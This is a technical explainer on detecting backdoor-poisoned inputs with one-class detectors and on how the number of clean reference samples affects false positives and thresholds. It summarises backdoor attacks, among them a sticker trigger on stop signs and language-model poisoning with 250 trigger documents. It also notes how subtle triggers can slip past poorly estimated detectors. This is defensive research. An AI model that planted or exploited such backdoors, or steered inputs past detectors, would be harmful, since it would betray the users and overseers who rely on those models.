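# One-class detection of poisoned inputs: how the size of the clean reference set affects coverage, compactness and false positives

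## Detecting poisoned inputs from clean examples alone

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. The model handles ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an output chosen by an attacker. Attackers commonly plant a backdoor by adding doctored examples to the training data. A poisoned input is any input that contains the trigger, whether it is in the training data or is given to the model after training.

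One-class detection is a family of defences against poisoned inputs. The defender gathers a small reference set of n inputs that can be trusted as clean, fits a description of what clean inputs look like, and treats anything outside that description as suspect. A detector with too few reference inputs flags harmless inputs. Adding more usually helps, though in some detectors it eventually makes performance worse.

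### A sticker on a stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) provide the standard example in *BadNets*, using a network that sorts U.S. traffic signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They pasted a yellow square, roughly the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of stop-sign images, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs, and trained the network on these together with the original images. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained only on clean images. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

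That gap of 0.7 points explains why ordinary testing offers so little protection. In the threat model of Gu and colleagues (the statement of what each side knows and can do), a user pays someone else to train a network, tests it on private held-out images, and accepts it if the accuracy reaches a target. Those images are all clean, so they contain no trigger to activate the hidden rule. A very careful user might have noticed that accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, but such a drop is not a reliable clue. In a parallel experiment on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel as the trigger, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 points.

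Language models are vulnerable to the same attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a small number of documents pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (the fragments of text a language model processes).

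### Filtering training data, screening inputs

One of the two points where a defender can look for poisoned inputs is the training set. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender holds all the suspect training data and controls the training, but does not know whether the data is poisoned, how much of it is, what the trigger is, or which output the attack targets. The defender trains a first classifier on the suspect data, uses it to examine every example, removes the flagged ones and trains again.

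The other point at which a detector can screen inputs is when they reach a finished model. *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the model comes from an outside source, with no information about how it was made. The detector then has to judge each input as it arrives and reject suspicious ones. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) screens inputs at the same point for text-to-image models, where the poisoned input is a prompt.

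A filter can search the whole suspect dataset, including its labels, for a group of examples that deviate in the same way. An input screen may have only a single unlabelled input and little time to classify it. A false positive from a filter wastes training data, while one from an input screen turns away a legitimate user.

### Why clean samples are what the defender has

Before an attack is discovered, the defender doesn't know the trigger. It might be a patch, a faint pattern blended over the whole image, a slight warping, or a change in the image's frequencies, and the defender can learn little about one kind from examples of another. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) argue more generally in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that anomalies are rare and diverse, which makes a complete model of them hard to learn. It is more practical, they argue, to model normal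 data and treat deviations from it as anomalies.

Clean samples are easier to come by. Xie and colleagues list several sources:

- test samples that accompany a finished model
- new data that the defender collects in a secure setting, for instance by taking photographs
- incoming inputs that a person has inspected by hand
- samples that an automated method, such as one named META-SIFT, has picked out of a contaminated collection as probably clean

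None of these sources of clean data is fully reliable. An attacker who supplied the model may also have supplied its test samples. Inspection by eye will catch a yellow square but not a trigger designed to be invisible. An automated filter cannot guarantee a clean set, and Ruff and colleagues point out that the more anomalies contaminate the data, the more they distort the boundary drawn around it. They also consider data that is known to be entirely clean rather rare in practice. Most work on backdoor detection assumes the defender has a small clean set. Yang and colleagues use 30 images per class, or 300 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Xie and colleagues use 2,000 images from the same collection.

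A reasonable objection to the one-class approach is that defenders should try harder to find some poisoned examples. *SAGE* (2026) starts from a handful of training examples, some verified as clean and others as poisoned, and classifies the rest by their similarity to these. Against three attacks on CIFAR-10, it recovers at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average, and it concludes that verifying examples of both kinds is a better use of effort than assembling a larger set presumed clean. That seems right for a defender who has caught an attack in progress, but it does not help someone who has no poisoned example to verify and does not know whether any exist.

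### From input to verdict

A one-class detector first turns each input into a list of numbers, its feature vector. Raw pixels make poor features because, as Ruff and colleagues illustrate, a white cat can be closer, pixel by pixel, to a white dog than to other cats. Detectors therefore take their features from inside a neural network. Yang and colleagues use the activations of a late layer of the classifier trained on the suspect data, since the trigger may affect these activations if the classifier has learned the backdoor. Li and colleagues deliberately perturb the image generator by scaling the attention scores that link a prompt's words to parts of the picture, and record how far the responses shift.

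The detector next fits a normal region, the set of feature vectors it accepts as clean. The simplest shape for this region is a sphere. *One-Class Classification* (Khan and Madden, 2013) describes a widely used method that finds the smallest sphere enclosing almost all the clean vectors. For example, with two features and four reference samples at (1, 2), (3, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 3), the smallest circle enclosing all four has its centre at (2, 2) and a radius of 1.

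The anomaly score s(x) is a number that grows as an input x looks less like the reference set. In this example it can be the distance from the centre, so an input at (2.5, 3.2) scores 1.3 and an input at (4, 4) scores about 2.8.

Finally, the detector flags the input if its score s(x) exceeds a threshold t. With t = 1.5, the detector accepts the first input and flags the second. With t = 1, the largest score among the four reference samples, it flags both. Four samples are not enough to tell whether the input at (2.5, 3.2) is poisoned or is an ordinary input slightly unlike the four that the defender happened to collect.

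The reference set is used both to fit the region and to set the threshold, and these uses interfere with each other. The fitted region sits close around the reference samples, so they score lower than fresh clean inputs, and a threshold taken from their scores will be too strict. Calibration fixes this by setting the threshold from the scores of clean samples that were not used in the fit.

The problem is acute in the detector of Yang and colleagues. For each inspected vector, it finds the closest weighted average of same-class reference vectors, using non-negative weights that sum to one. The residual, which is the part of the vector that the average fails to reproduce, serves as the evidence of poisoning. If the inspected vector is itself in the reference set, the best average puts nearly all the weight on that vector and leaves a residual near zero. The procedure therefore removes each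 reference vector from the set before reconstructing it from the others. Thirty samples then give thirty scores, each from a fit to the other 29. Setting ten samples aside for calibration would be simpler but would leave only twenty for the fit.

This detector goes beyond one-class detection by also searching the suspect data for a direction in which many residuals shift together. Yang and colleagues add this step because a clean sample can also leave a large residual when the references cover too little of the clean variation. SET, Li and colleagues' detector, learns the boundary of the region during the fit instead of relying on a manually set threshold.

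### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 clean inputs and 100 poisoned ones, with these invented results:

| | Clean inputs | Poisoned inputs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 50 | 90 |
| Accepted | 950 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 |

Coverage is the share of future clean inputs that fall inside the normal region. The estimate here is 950/1,000, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags, and always equals one minus the coverage. Here it is 50/1,000, or 5%. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of poisoned inputs that the detector flags. Here it is 90/100, or 90%.

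A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, and vice versa. *TraceGuard* (2026), which filters training data that pair images with text, reports a mean detection rate of 98.44% at a false positive rate of 5.38%. The rival with the highest detection rate reached 46.90% at a false positive rate of 23.04%, so it was worse on both measures. If the rival had flagged fewer clean examples than TraceGuard, the choice between them would have depended on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

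Poisoned inputs are usually scarce, so a detector with these rates can still raise far more false alarms than real ones. If 100 inputs in 100,000 carry the trigger, a detector with the rates in the table catches 90 of them and flags 4,995 clean inputs, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. The imbalance was greater for the poisoned language model, whose 250 poisoned documents made up about 420,000 tokens in a corpus of 260 billion. A filter with a 5% false positive rate would discard 13 billion clean tokens from that corpus if its errors fell evenly over the text.

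Coverage and the detection rate both depend on the threshold, but a third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not. It is the probability that a random poisoned input scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting as half. For example, if four clean inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 6 and three poisoned inputs score 4, 5 and 7, the poisoned input scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 83%. A threshold of 3.5 catches all three poisoned inputs but flags one of the four clean ones, while a threshold of 6.5 flags no clean inputs but misses two of the poisoned ones.

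That makes AUROC a good measure of how well the scores separate clean inputs from poisoned ones, but not of whether the defender chose a sensible threshold. Papers are more useful when they also report detection and false positive rates at a particular threshold. Against an attack that warps images slightly, Xie and colleagues report an AUROC of 99.7% and add that some threshold catches more than 97% of poisoned inputs with under 1% false positives. A defender still has to find that threshold using only clean samples.

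In most backdoor research, as here, "positive" means poisoned, but part of the one-class literature uses the word for the class that the detector learns, which is the clean one. In the convention of Khan and Madden, the 50 flagged clean inputs in the table are false negatives, and the 10 accepted poisoned inputs are false positives. When they write that nothing is known about the false positives if the training data contain no outliers, they mean that clean samples can't be used to estimate how many outliers the detector accepts. Their statement would be wrong in the backdoor sense, because clean samples are what a defender needs to estimate how often clean inputs get flagged. The direction of scores also varies between papers, and the detector of Xie and colleagues rejects inputs with low scores rather than high ones.

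### Compactness at a stated coverage

A defender with only clean samples can estimate coverage but not the detection rate. Maximising coverage alone would be a mistake, because a threshold high enough to accept every input gives 100% coverage and a detection rate of zero.

Compactness supplies the missing pressure. It describes how little of the feature space the normal region takes up at a given coverage. Ruff and colleagues define the ideal region as the smallest one that still holds a required share of clean inputs:

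C(α) = the region C of least volume for which P(C) ≥ 1 − α

P(C) is the probability that a clean input falls in the accepted region C, and α is the false positive rate that the defender will tolerate. For a single feature that follows the standard normal distribution, with α = 5%, the smallest region that covers 95% of clean inputs is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, which has a length of 3.92. The interval from −1.75 to 2.33 also covers 95% but has a length of 4.08, and the region below 1.645 covers 95% but has infinite length. All three regions have the same false positive rate, but only the last accepts a poisoned input at −5.

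Interval lengths should be compared only at the same coverage. On the same curve, the interval from −1.28 to 1.28 has a length of only 2.56, much shorter than the others, but it flags one clean input in five. At 99% coverage, the shortest interval runs from −2.58 to 2.58, a length of 5.15, and it accepts a poisoned input at 2.2 that the shortest 95% interval would flag. Someone who compared only the lengths would prefer the 80% interval to the 99% one without learning which detector describes clean data better.

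Compactness is only a proxy for the detection rate. A smaller region generally leaves less room for poisoned inputs. Ruff and colleagues note that some one-class methods implicitly treat anomalies as equally likely anywhere in the data space. Under that assumption, the share of anomalies that goes undetected equals the share of the space that the region fills. But attackers need not spread their inputs evenly. One of the attacks that Yang and colleagues test is designed to make poisoned samples harder to separate from clean ones in feature space, and even the most compact region will accept an input that lands in the middle of the clean samples.

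The ideal region depends on the true distribution of clean inputs, which the defender never knows. A real detector estimates the region and the threshold from n clean samples. How do coverage, compactness, the false positive rate, the detection rate and AUROC change as n grows?

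## What goes wrong with too few clean samples

A small reference set leads to false positives in two ways. It may contain no example of some ordinary kind of input, so the detector flags inputs of that kind. Or it may contain every kind but too few examples to show how the features vary together, so the detector fits a region of the wrong shape. The number of samples needed to include every kind depends on how rare the kinds are, while the number needed to get the shape right depends mainly on the number of features.

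### Missing clusters

Clean inputs often fall into clusters, groups of one kind that lie close together in feature space. Photographs of stop signs in snow might form one. If a cluster accounts for a share p of clean inputs, one random sample misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent samples all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n

A cluster that makes up 5% of clean inputs has about a 21% chance of being absent from 30 random samples and a 0.6% chance of being absent from 100. A 1% cluster has a 37% chance of being absent from 100. For a 95% chance of at least one example, the defender needs 59 samples for the 5% cluster and 299 for the 1% cluster, or roughly 3/p, where p is the cluster's share of clean inputs.

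If the snow photographs lie far from all the others, a detector fitted without them will flag nearly all of them. That adds only about 5 percentage points to the overall false positive rate, but in a snowy region the system would reject almost every stop sign.

The risk also grows with the number of classes. Suppose each of ten classes has one cluster that makes up 5% of its images. With 30 reference images per class, as in the detector of Yang and colleagues, the chance that at least one class's reference set misses its cluster is about 91%. Even a cluster that appears may be represented by a single image, which does not show how far the cluster extends. The chance of drawing at most one image from a 5% cluster is 55% with 30 samples and under 4% with 100.

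All these figures assume that the clean samples are drawn at random from the same mix of inputs the detector will later receive. If a defender takes every photograph on one sunny afternoon, the set will contain no snow, however large n is. Deliberately sampling different conditions can cover the clusters with fewer samples than random draws would need.

### Estimating the unseen share

The defender rarely has a list of clusters, let alone their shares. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing's team found while deciphering Enigma messages, gets around this by counting the kinds that appear exactly once:

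estimated unseen share = (number of kinds seen once) / n

Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, describes an observer who has seen zebras six times, elephants three times and a lion once. One of the ten sightings is the only one of its species, so the estimated chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is 10%. The same estimate applies to a clean reference set. Suppose the set contains 30 photographs of stop signs: 12 in sunshine, 9 under cloud, 6 at dusk, and one each in snow, in fog and behind a branch. Three of the 30 are the only ones of their kind, so an estimated 10% of clean inputs are of a kind missing from the set.

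The estimate works because the defender nearly missed any kind that appears only once. If the snow photograph is removed, the other 29 contain no snow. Removing each photograph in turn shows how often the remaining 29 include none of the same kind.

The estimate is rough when n is small. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case expected squared error, or risk, between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. The square root gives a typical worst-case error of about 14 percentage points at n = 30 and 8 at n = 100. An estimate of 10% from 30 photographs is therefore compatible with an unseen share near zero or above 20%. An estimate of zero does not mean that the set is complete, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) warns against assigning zero probability to everything absent from a sample.

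Sorting photographs into kinds also takes judgement, and no two feature vectors are exactly alike, so Maurer uses distances instead of kinds. Suppose a detector flags an input when it lies further than r from every reference sample. Its false positive rate is the probability that a new clean input lies that far from all of them. The estimate of this rate is the share of reference samples that lie further than r from all the others.

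For example, suppose a reference set has five samples with a single feature, at 1, 2, 2.5, 4 and 7. With r = 1.2, the samples at 4 and 7 have no neighbour within that distance, so the estimated false positive rate is 40%. With r = 2, only the sample at 7 is isolated, and the estimate falls to 20%. The larger radius also makes the region less compact, because the total length the detector accepts grows from 7.8 to 10.

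Maurer proves that the root-mean-square error of this estimate is at most √(7/n) for any distribution of clean inputs. This bound is weak for small sets, at 26 percentage points for n = 100 and 8 for n = 1,000. The actual error may be much smaller, but for some distributions the false positive rate depends heavily on a single sample. In one of Maurer's constructions, nearly all clean inputs lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in a very high-dimensional space, where random points are about 1.41 apart, and a few lie at the centre. With r = 1.2, a detector without a central sample flags almost every new clean input. Adding one central sample brings the false positive rate to zero, because every point on the sphere is within 1.2 of the centre. The detector then also accepts any poisoned input inside the sphere.

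### Distance when features vary together

A reference set can include every cluster and still give a poor picture of a cluster's shape. The standard way to describe that shape is with a mean and a covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. The Mahalanobis distance uses both. For an input with feature vector x, its square is

D²(x) = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

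where m is the mean of the reference vectors, S is their covariance matrix and S⁻¹ is its inverse. With a single feature, D is simply the number of standard deviations between x and the mean.

With two features, Mahalanobis distance depends on the correlation between them. Suppose both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the centre by ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are about 1.1 and 10. The second point is suspicious because one feature is high while the other is low, although neither value is unusual alone. A trigger that disturbs the usual relationship between features could similarly increase an input's Mahalanobis distance.

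If clean features follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution with a known mean and covariance, D² follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, where d is the number of features. The average D² is then d. For d = 50, 1% of clean inputs score above about 76, so 76 is the textbook threshold for a 1% false positive rate.

### Why new clean inputs score too high

In practice, the defender has to estimate the mean and covariance from n reference samples. Ververidis and Kotropoulos (2009), in *Information Loss of the Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimensions*, explain that the chi-square result no longer holds in this case. The scores of samples used in the fit follow a different distribution from the scores of new samples.

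Factory engineers face the same problem when they learn what normal production looks like from a limited run and then monitor new items. The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* gives both distributions. For a reference sample, D² is (n − 1)²/n times a variable with the Beta distribution with parameters d/2 and (n − d − 1)/2. For a new clean input, it is d(n² − 1)/(n(n − d)) times a variable with the F distribution with d and n − d degrees of freedom. The averages follow:

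reference samples: d(n − 1)/n

new clean inputs: d(n² − 1)/(n(n − d − 2))

The average for new inputs is finite only when n exceeds d + 2. With d = 50, the formulas and the F distribution give these results:

| n | Average D², reference samples | Average D², new clean inputs | New clean inputs above the 1% chi-square threshold |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 49.5 | 104.2 | 83% |
| 200 | 49.8 | 67.6 | 27% |
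| 500 | 49.9 | 55.8 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 50.0 | 52.7 | 2.5% |

With 100 clean samples, a threshold meant to flag one in a hundred clean inputs actually flags about five in six. The reference scores don't reveal the problem, because their average stays close to the textbook value of 50. No reference sample can score above (n − 1)²/n, which is 98 here, and the average new clean input scores higher than that.

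The cause is overfitting. A covariance matrix for 50 features has 1,275 separate entries, and 100 samples will by chance vary very little in some directions. The fitted covariance therefore understates how much clean inputs vary in those directions. Because the distance uses the inverse of the covariance, it magnifies the normal deviations of new clean inputs there. For large sets with d features and n samples, the inflation factor is roughly 1/(1 − d/n), which means a doubling when there are twice as many samples as features and an increase of about 11% when there are ten times as many.

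When n is no greater than d, the covariance matrix has no inverse. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) point out in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* that n samples can show variation in at most n − 1 directions. With 60 samples and 768 features, at least 709 directions have an estimated variance of zero. Software often substitutes a pseudoinverse, which gives those directions no weight. A trigger that moved an input only along those directions would leave the input's score unchanged, so too few samples can cause missed detections as well as false alarms.

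Talur and colleagues measured the effect in a detector of unfamiliar kinds of chatbot requests, which has the same structure as a detector of poisoned inputs. They trained a language model on five examples of each familiar kind of request, then varied only the number of samples used to estimate the covariance. Increasing it from 60 to about 30,000 raised the AUROC from 85.0% to 98.9%, with most of the gain coming by 400. At a threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar requests, the false positive rate fell from 38% to 4%. The features were already good enough to separate familiar from unfamiliar requests, but the detector performed worse when the covariance was poorly estimated.

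### The same gap in learned features

Training the encoder (the neural network that supplies the features) on the reference samples adds another source of overfitting. Training adjusts a very large number of weights to bring these samples close together, and it can do this partly by using their accidental details. New clean inputs lack those details, so they tend to land farther from the cluster. The formulas above don't describe this effect because they treat the features as fixed before the fit.

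Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, fitted a Gaussian to each class of CIFAR-10, using 5,000 training images per class and the 2,048 last-layer features of ResNet-101, a common image classifier. New images of a class lay much further from the fitted centre than the training images did. Maciejewski et al. attribute this gap to having too few images to estimate the covariance. However, the network had trained on the same images, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from the network itself.

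Their simulations leave out the network to isolate the covariance problem. With 2,000 Gaussian features and 5,000 samples, an unfamiliar input had to be more than about 62 from the centre to stand out from new clean ones. With 20,000 samples, the distance was about 50. These unsquared distances agree with the formula, which puts a typical new clean input at about 58 with 5,000 samples and 47 with 20,000. Inputs that differed strongly from the clean ones were easy to detect with either sample size. Having too few samples mainly hid inputs closer to the clean ones, and a subtle trigger would probably produce inputs of that kind.

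### Repairing the covariance

The most common repair is shrinkage. It blends the estimated covariance with a much simpler one that treats every direction alike:

S_α = (1 − α)S + α(tr(S)/d)I

Here tr(S)/d is the average variance of the features, I is the identity matrix, and α sets the amount of blending. Shrinkage raises the smallest estimated variances and lowers the largest, so the matrix has an inverse even when n is below d.

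Suppose the reference samples have a variance of 9.9 in one direction and 0.1 in another. Shrinkage with α = 0.1 changes these variances to 9.41 and 0.59. For an input one unit from the centre in the narrow direction, the score falls from 1/0.1 = 10 to 1/0.59 = 1.7. This prevents a false alarm if the variance was low only because the sample was small, but if clean inputs really do vary that little and a trigger caused the deviation, shrinkage has removed most of the evidence of poisoning.

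Talur and colleagues compared the plain estimate, using a pseudoinverse where necessary, with shrinkage at α = 0.1. All the tests used 768 features:

| Dataset | Samples for the covariance | AUROC, plain | AUROC, shrinkage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ROSTD, 3 broad kinds of request | 15 | 71.4% | 94.9% |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6% | 90.2% |
| ROSTD, original kinds | 60 | 85.1% | 94.4% |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.3% | 94.8% |
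| CLINC150 | 1,500 | 96.1% | 96.1% |

The datasets differ in difficulty, but the pattern also appears within CLINC150. Shrinkage had a large advantage when there were few kinds of request, and therefore few samples, but the advantage disappeared as the number of kinds grew.

A large set therefore needs less shrinkage. In *The incredible shrinking covariance estimator*, Theiler (2012) simulated aerial images with 224 colour channels and found that the best α fell by several orders of magnitude as the number of samples grew. A defender who collects 3,000 samples but keeps the α that suited 30 loses sensitivity needlessly.

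A more drastic version keeps each feature's variance and sets all the covariances to zero. It needs far fewer samples but can't detect a broken relationship between features. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) would both score 2. Talur and colleagues found this version about as good as shrinkage on SNIPS with 25 samples, but slightly worse than the plain estimate on CLINC150 with 1,500. Maciejewski and colleagues also tried a covariance shared by all classes, which pools their samples but assumes that every class has the same shape. None of the versions they tested was best on every benchmark.

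### Using fewer features

Lowering d, the number of features, reduces the inflation. With 100 samples and 10 features instead of 50, the squared Mahalanobis distance of new clean inputs averages 11.4, compared with a textbook value of 10, and the 1% chi-square threshold flags about 3% of those inputs.

The effect of dropping features on detection depends on the direction in which the trigger shifts inputs. Suppose it shifts them by six standard deviations in a direction that the detector keeps. With 50 features, the average poisoned input scores about 178, below the correct 1% threshold of 195. With 10 features, it scores about 52, well above the correct threshold of 28. Dropping 40 features that the trigger doesn't affect therefore makes a poisoned input likely to be caught rather than missed. But if the shift is in a direction that the defender dropped, it doesn't change the score.

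The defender has to choose which directions to keep without seeing a poisoned example. A common method, principal component analysis, keeps the directions in which clean inputs vary most, but a trigger may show up best in a direction where clean inputs hardly vary.

### Scoring each sample from the others

The leave-one-out scoring that Yang and colleagues use for their reconstructions also works with the Mahalanobis distance. The defender measures each reference sample against a mean and covariance fitted to the other n − 1 samples, then sets the threshold from these distances.

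Refitting the covariance n times would be slow, but Theiler describes a shortcut that needs only one matrix inversion. In the simplest case, with a known mean of zero and no shrinkage, a sample that scores r when it is part of the fit scores

r / (1 − r/(n − 1))

when it is left out. (Here r includes a small adjustment for fitting to n − 1 samples.) With n = 100, a score of 49.5 becomes 99, close to the average of 104 for new clean inputs.

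If the features are Gaussian, the defender can also calculate the threshold. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) derives outlier rules from the F distribution and says the correction matters only for small training sets. *Class Distillation with Mahalanobis Contrast* (2025) instead adds each new input to the sample before computing the mean and covariance, then compares the result with a Beta distribution. Real features are seldom exactly Gaussian, which is a reason to prefer leave-one-out scores.

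Either method corrects the false positive rate without improving the fitted shape, but poisoned inputs become harder to detect. With 50 features and 100 samples, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate rises from 76 to about 195. A trigger would then have to shift inputs by about 6.6 standard deviations for their average score to reach the threshold, compared with about 5.1 if the defender knew the true mean and covariance.

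## How sample size limits the alarm threshold

After settling on a scoring function, a defender must choose the score that triggers the alarm, using only clean scores. The size of the reference set affects this choice even if the scoring function stays fixed. Extra clean samples make the detector more lenient under one common rule and stricter under another.

To isolate the effect, suppose clean scores follow the standard normal distribution and poisoned scores have the same spread but a mean of 4. The AUROC is then 99.8% for every n, so all the differences below come from the threshold.

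### The highest clean score

The simplest rule flags any input that scores higher than every reference sample. If a new clean input comes from the same distribution as the n reference samples, each of the n + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the rule's expected false positive rate is 1/(n + 1).

| n | Average threshold | Average false positive rate | Poisoned inputs missed at the average threshold |
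|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 2.04 | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.0% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.1% | 22% |

When the alarm threshold is the highest score among the clean samples, adding a sample can raise the threshold but never lower it. With 10,000 samples, the average threshold is 3.85 and the detector misses 44% of poisoned inputs. A defender who would accept a 1% false positive rate gets 0.01% instead, and misses more attacks as a result.

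The rule also depends entirely on one sample. A single poisoned input with a score of 5 in the reference set would raise the threshold to at least 5, and the detector would miss at least 84% of later poisoned inputs.

### A quantile of the clean scores

A better rule fixes the tolerated false positive rate α first and lets the rank of the threshold depend on n. This is the approach of conformal prediction, a family of methods that calibrate any scoring function by ranking new scores among held-out ones. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, apply it to outlier detection. With high scores marking suspicious inputs, the p-value of a new input x is

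p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1)

where n now counts only the samples used for calibration. The detector flags x if p(x) ≤ α. For a clean input, every rank among the n + 1 scores is equally likely, so the chance of a flag is at most α, whatever the distribution of the scores. The rule amounts to setting the threshold at the ℓ-th highest calibration score, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down.

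With n calibration samples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which an input gets when it scores higher than every sample. A 1% rule therefore needs at least 99 samples to flag anything. With 98, even the most anomalous input has a p-value of 1/99, just over 1%, and passes. A 5% rule needs at least 19 samples and a 0.1% rule needs at least 999. A defender who wants a separate threshold for each class needs that many calibration samples in every class.

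At n = 99, the 1% threshold is the highest calibration score. It remains the highest score as n grows to 198, while the average false positive rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, as it would under the first rule. At n = 199, the threshold drops to the second-highest score and the average rate returns to 1%. In the running example, this extra sample cuts the share of missed poisoned inputs from about 10% to 6%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives the size of this rounding effect, which is less than 1/(n + 1) and is zero when α(n + 1) is a whole number. For a 1% target, 99, 199 and 999 are therefore better sample sizes than 198 or 998.

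When n is large, the threshold no longer depends on one sample, so a single bad reference score does little harm, but several can be harmful. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that outliers hidden in the calibration data usually push the false positive rate well below its target. Suppose ten of 999 calibration samples are poisoned. They fill most of the top ten places, and the threshold rises from about 2.3 to about 3.0. False positives fall to 0.15%, while misses rise from 5% to 15%. The defender would notice the drop in false alarms but not the rise in misses. If the hidden outliers scored lower than clean inputs, false positives would increase instead.

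### Why the achieved rate varies

The 1% false positive rate in the conformal rule is an average over all the calibration sets the defender might have drawn. The defender has only one, and its scores fix the actual rate for as long as the threshold stays in use, so an unlucky draw raises the false alarm rate for every user. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes the related point that the p-values of later inputs depend on one another because they share the same calibration set.

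If scores are continuous, the distribution of the achieved rate has a simple form. For each calibration score, let u be the share of all clean inputs that score higher. These shares behave like n random numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The threshold is the ℓ-th highest score, so the achieved false positive rate is the ℓ-th smallest of the n numbers. For that number to equal u, ℓ − 1 of the others must fall below u and n − ℓ above it, which gives a probability density proportional to

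u^(ℓ−1) (1 − u)^(n−ℓ)

This is the Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ. Its mean is ℓ/(n + 1). For a 1% target it gives the following results:

| n | Rank of the threshold | Average false positive rate | Range for 90% of calibration sets |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99 | highest | 1% | 0.05% to 3.0% |
| 999 | 10th highest | 1% | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 9,999 | 100th highest | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

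With 99 samples, one defender in twenty ends up with a false positive rate of about 3% or more, three times the target. With 999 samples, the corresponding rate is about 1.6%.

Bates and colleagues point out that the relative spread of the achieved rate is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), where nα is the expected number of calibration samples above the threshold. A 1% target therefore needs ten times as many samples as a 10% target for the same relative precision. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) calls 1,000 calibration samples sufficient for most purposes. That seems right for a 10% target, where the achieved rate is typically within one percentage point of the target. At 1%, the typical deviation is about 0.3 points, nearly a third of the target. Defenders can run this calculation before they collect any data, as *Safe,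 Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) suggests for detectors in automatic control systems.

### Guaranteeing the rate for one reference set

Defenders who want assurance about their particular threshold can ask for a false positive rate of at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. A threshold with this property is called a tolerance limit. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) traces the idea to Samuel Wilks in 1941.

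The strictest requirement on n comes from the highest calibration score. Consider the true cutoff that only a share α of clean inputs exceed. The highest calibration score is too low if all n samples fall below that cutoff, which has probability (1 − α)^n. The defender therefore needs

(1 − α)^n ≤ δ

For δ = 5%, this gives 59 samples for a 5% false positive rate and 299 for a 1% rate. These are the same sizes needed to catch a 5% or a 1% cluster, because the sample must likewise include at least one of the highest-scoring 5% or 1% of clean inputs. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) observes that if the highest score can't provide the guarantee, no lower score can. A 1% rate therefore needs at least 299 samples under any rule that uses only the ranks of the scores.

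With more samples, the threshold can move down the ranking. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, set out the general rule. If the threshold is the k-th smallest of n calibration scores, the probability that the true false positive rate exceeds α is

v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j), summed over j from k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples from n. The defender takes the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ. For a 1% target, the second-highest score becomes usable at 473 samples and the fifth-highest at 913. The table compares this rule at 95% confidence with the ordinary conformal rule in the running example:

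| n | Conformal rule: rank | Misses | Guaranteed rule: rank | Misses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99 | highest | 7% | none available | – |
| 299 | 3rd highest | 5% | highest | 13% |
| 999 | 10th highest | 5% | 5th highest | 8% |
| 9,999 | 100th highest | 5% | 84th highest | 5% |

A defender who knew the true 99% cutoff would miss 4.7% of poisoned inputs, and the conformal rule comes close to that rate with a few hundred calibration samples. Beyond that, more samples mostly reduce the extra misses that come from setting the threshold high enough to be confident about the false positive rate.

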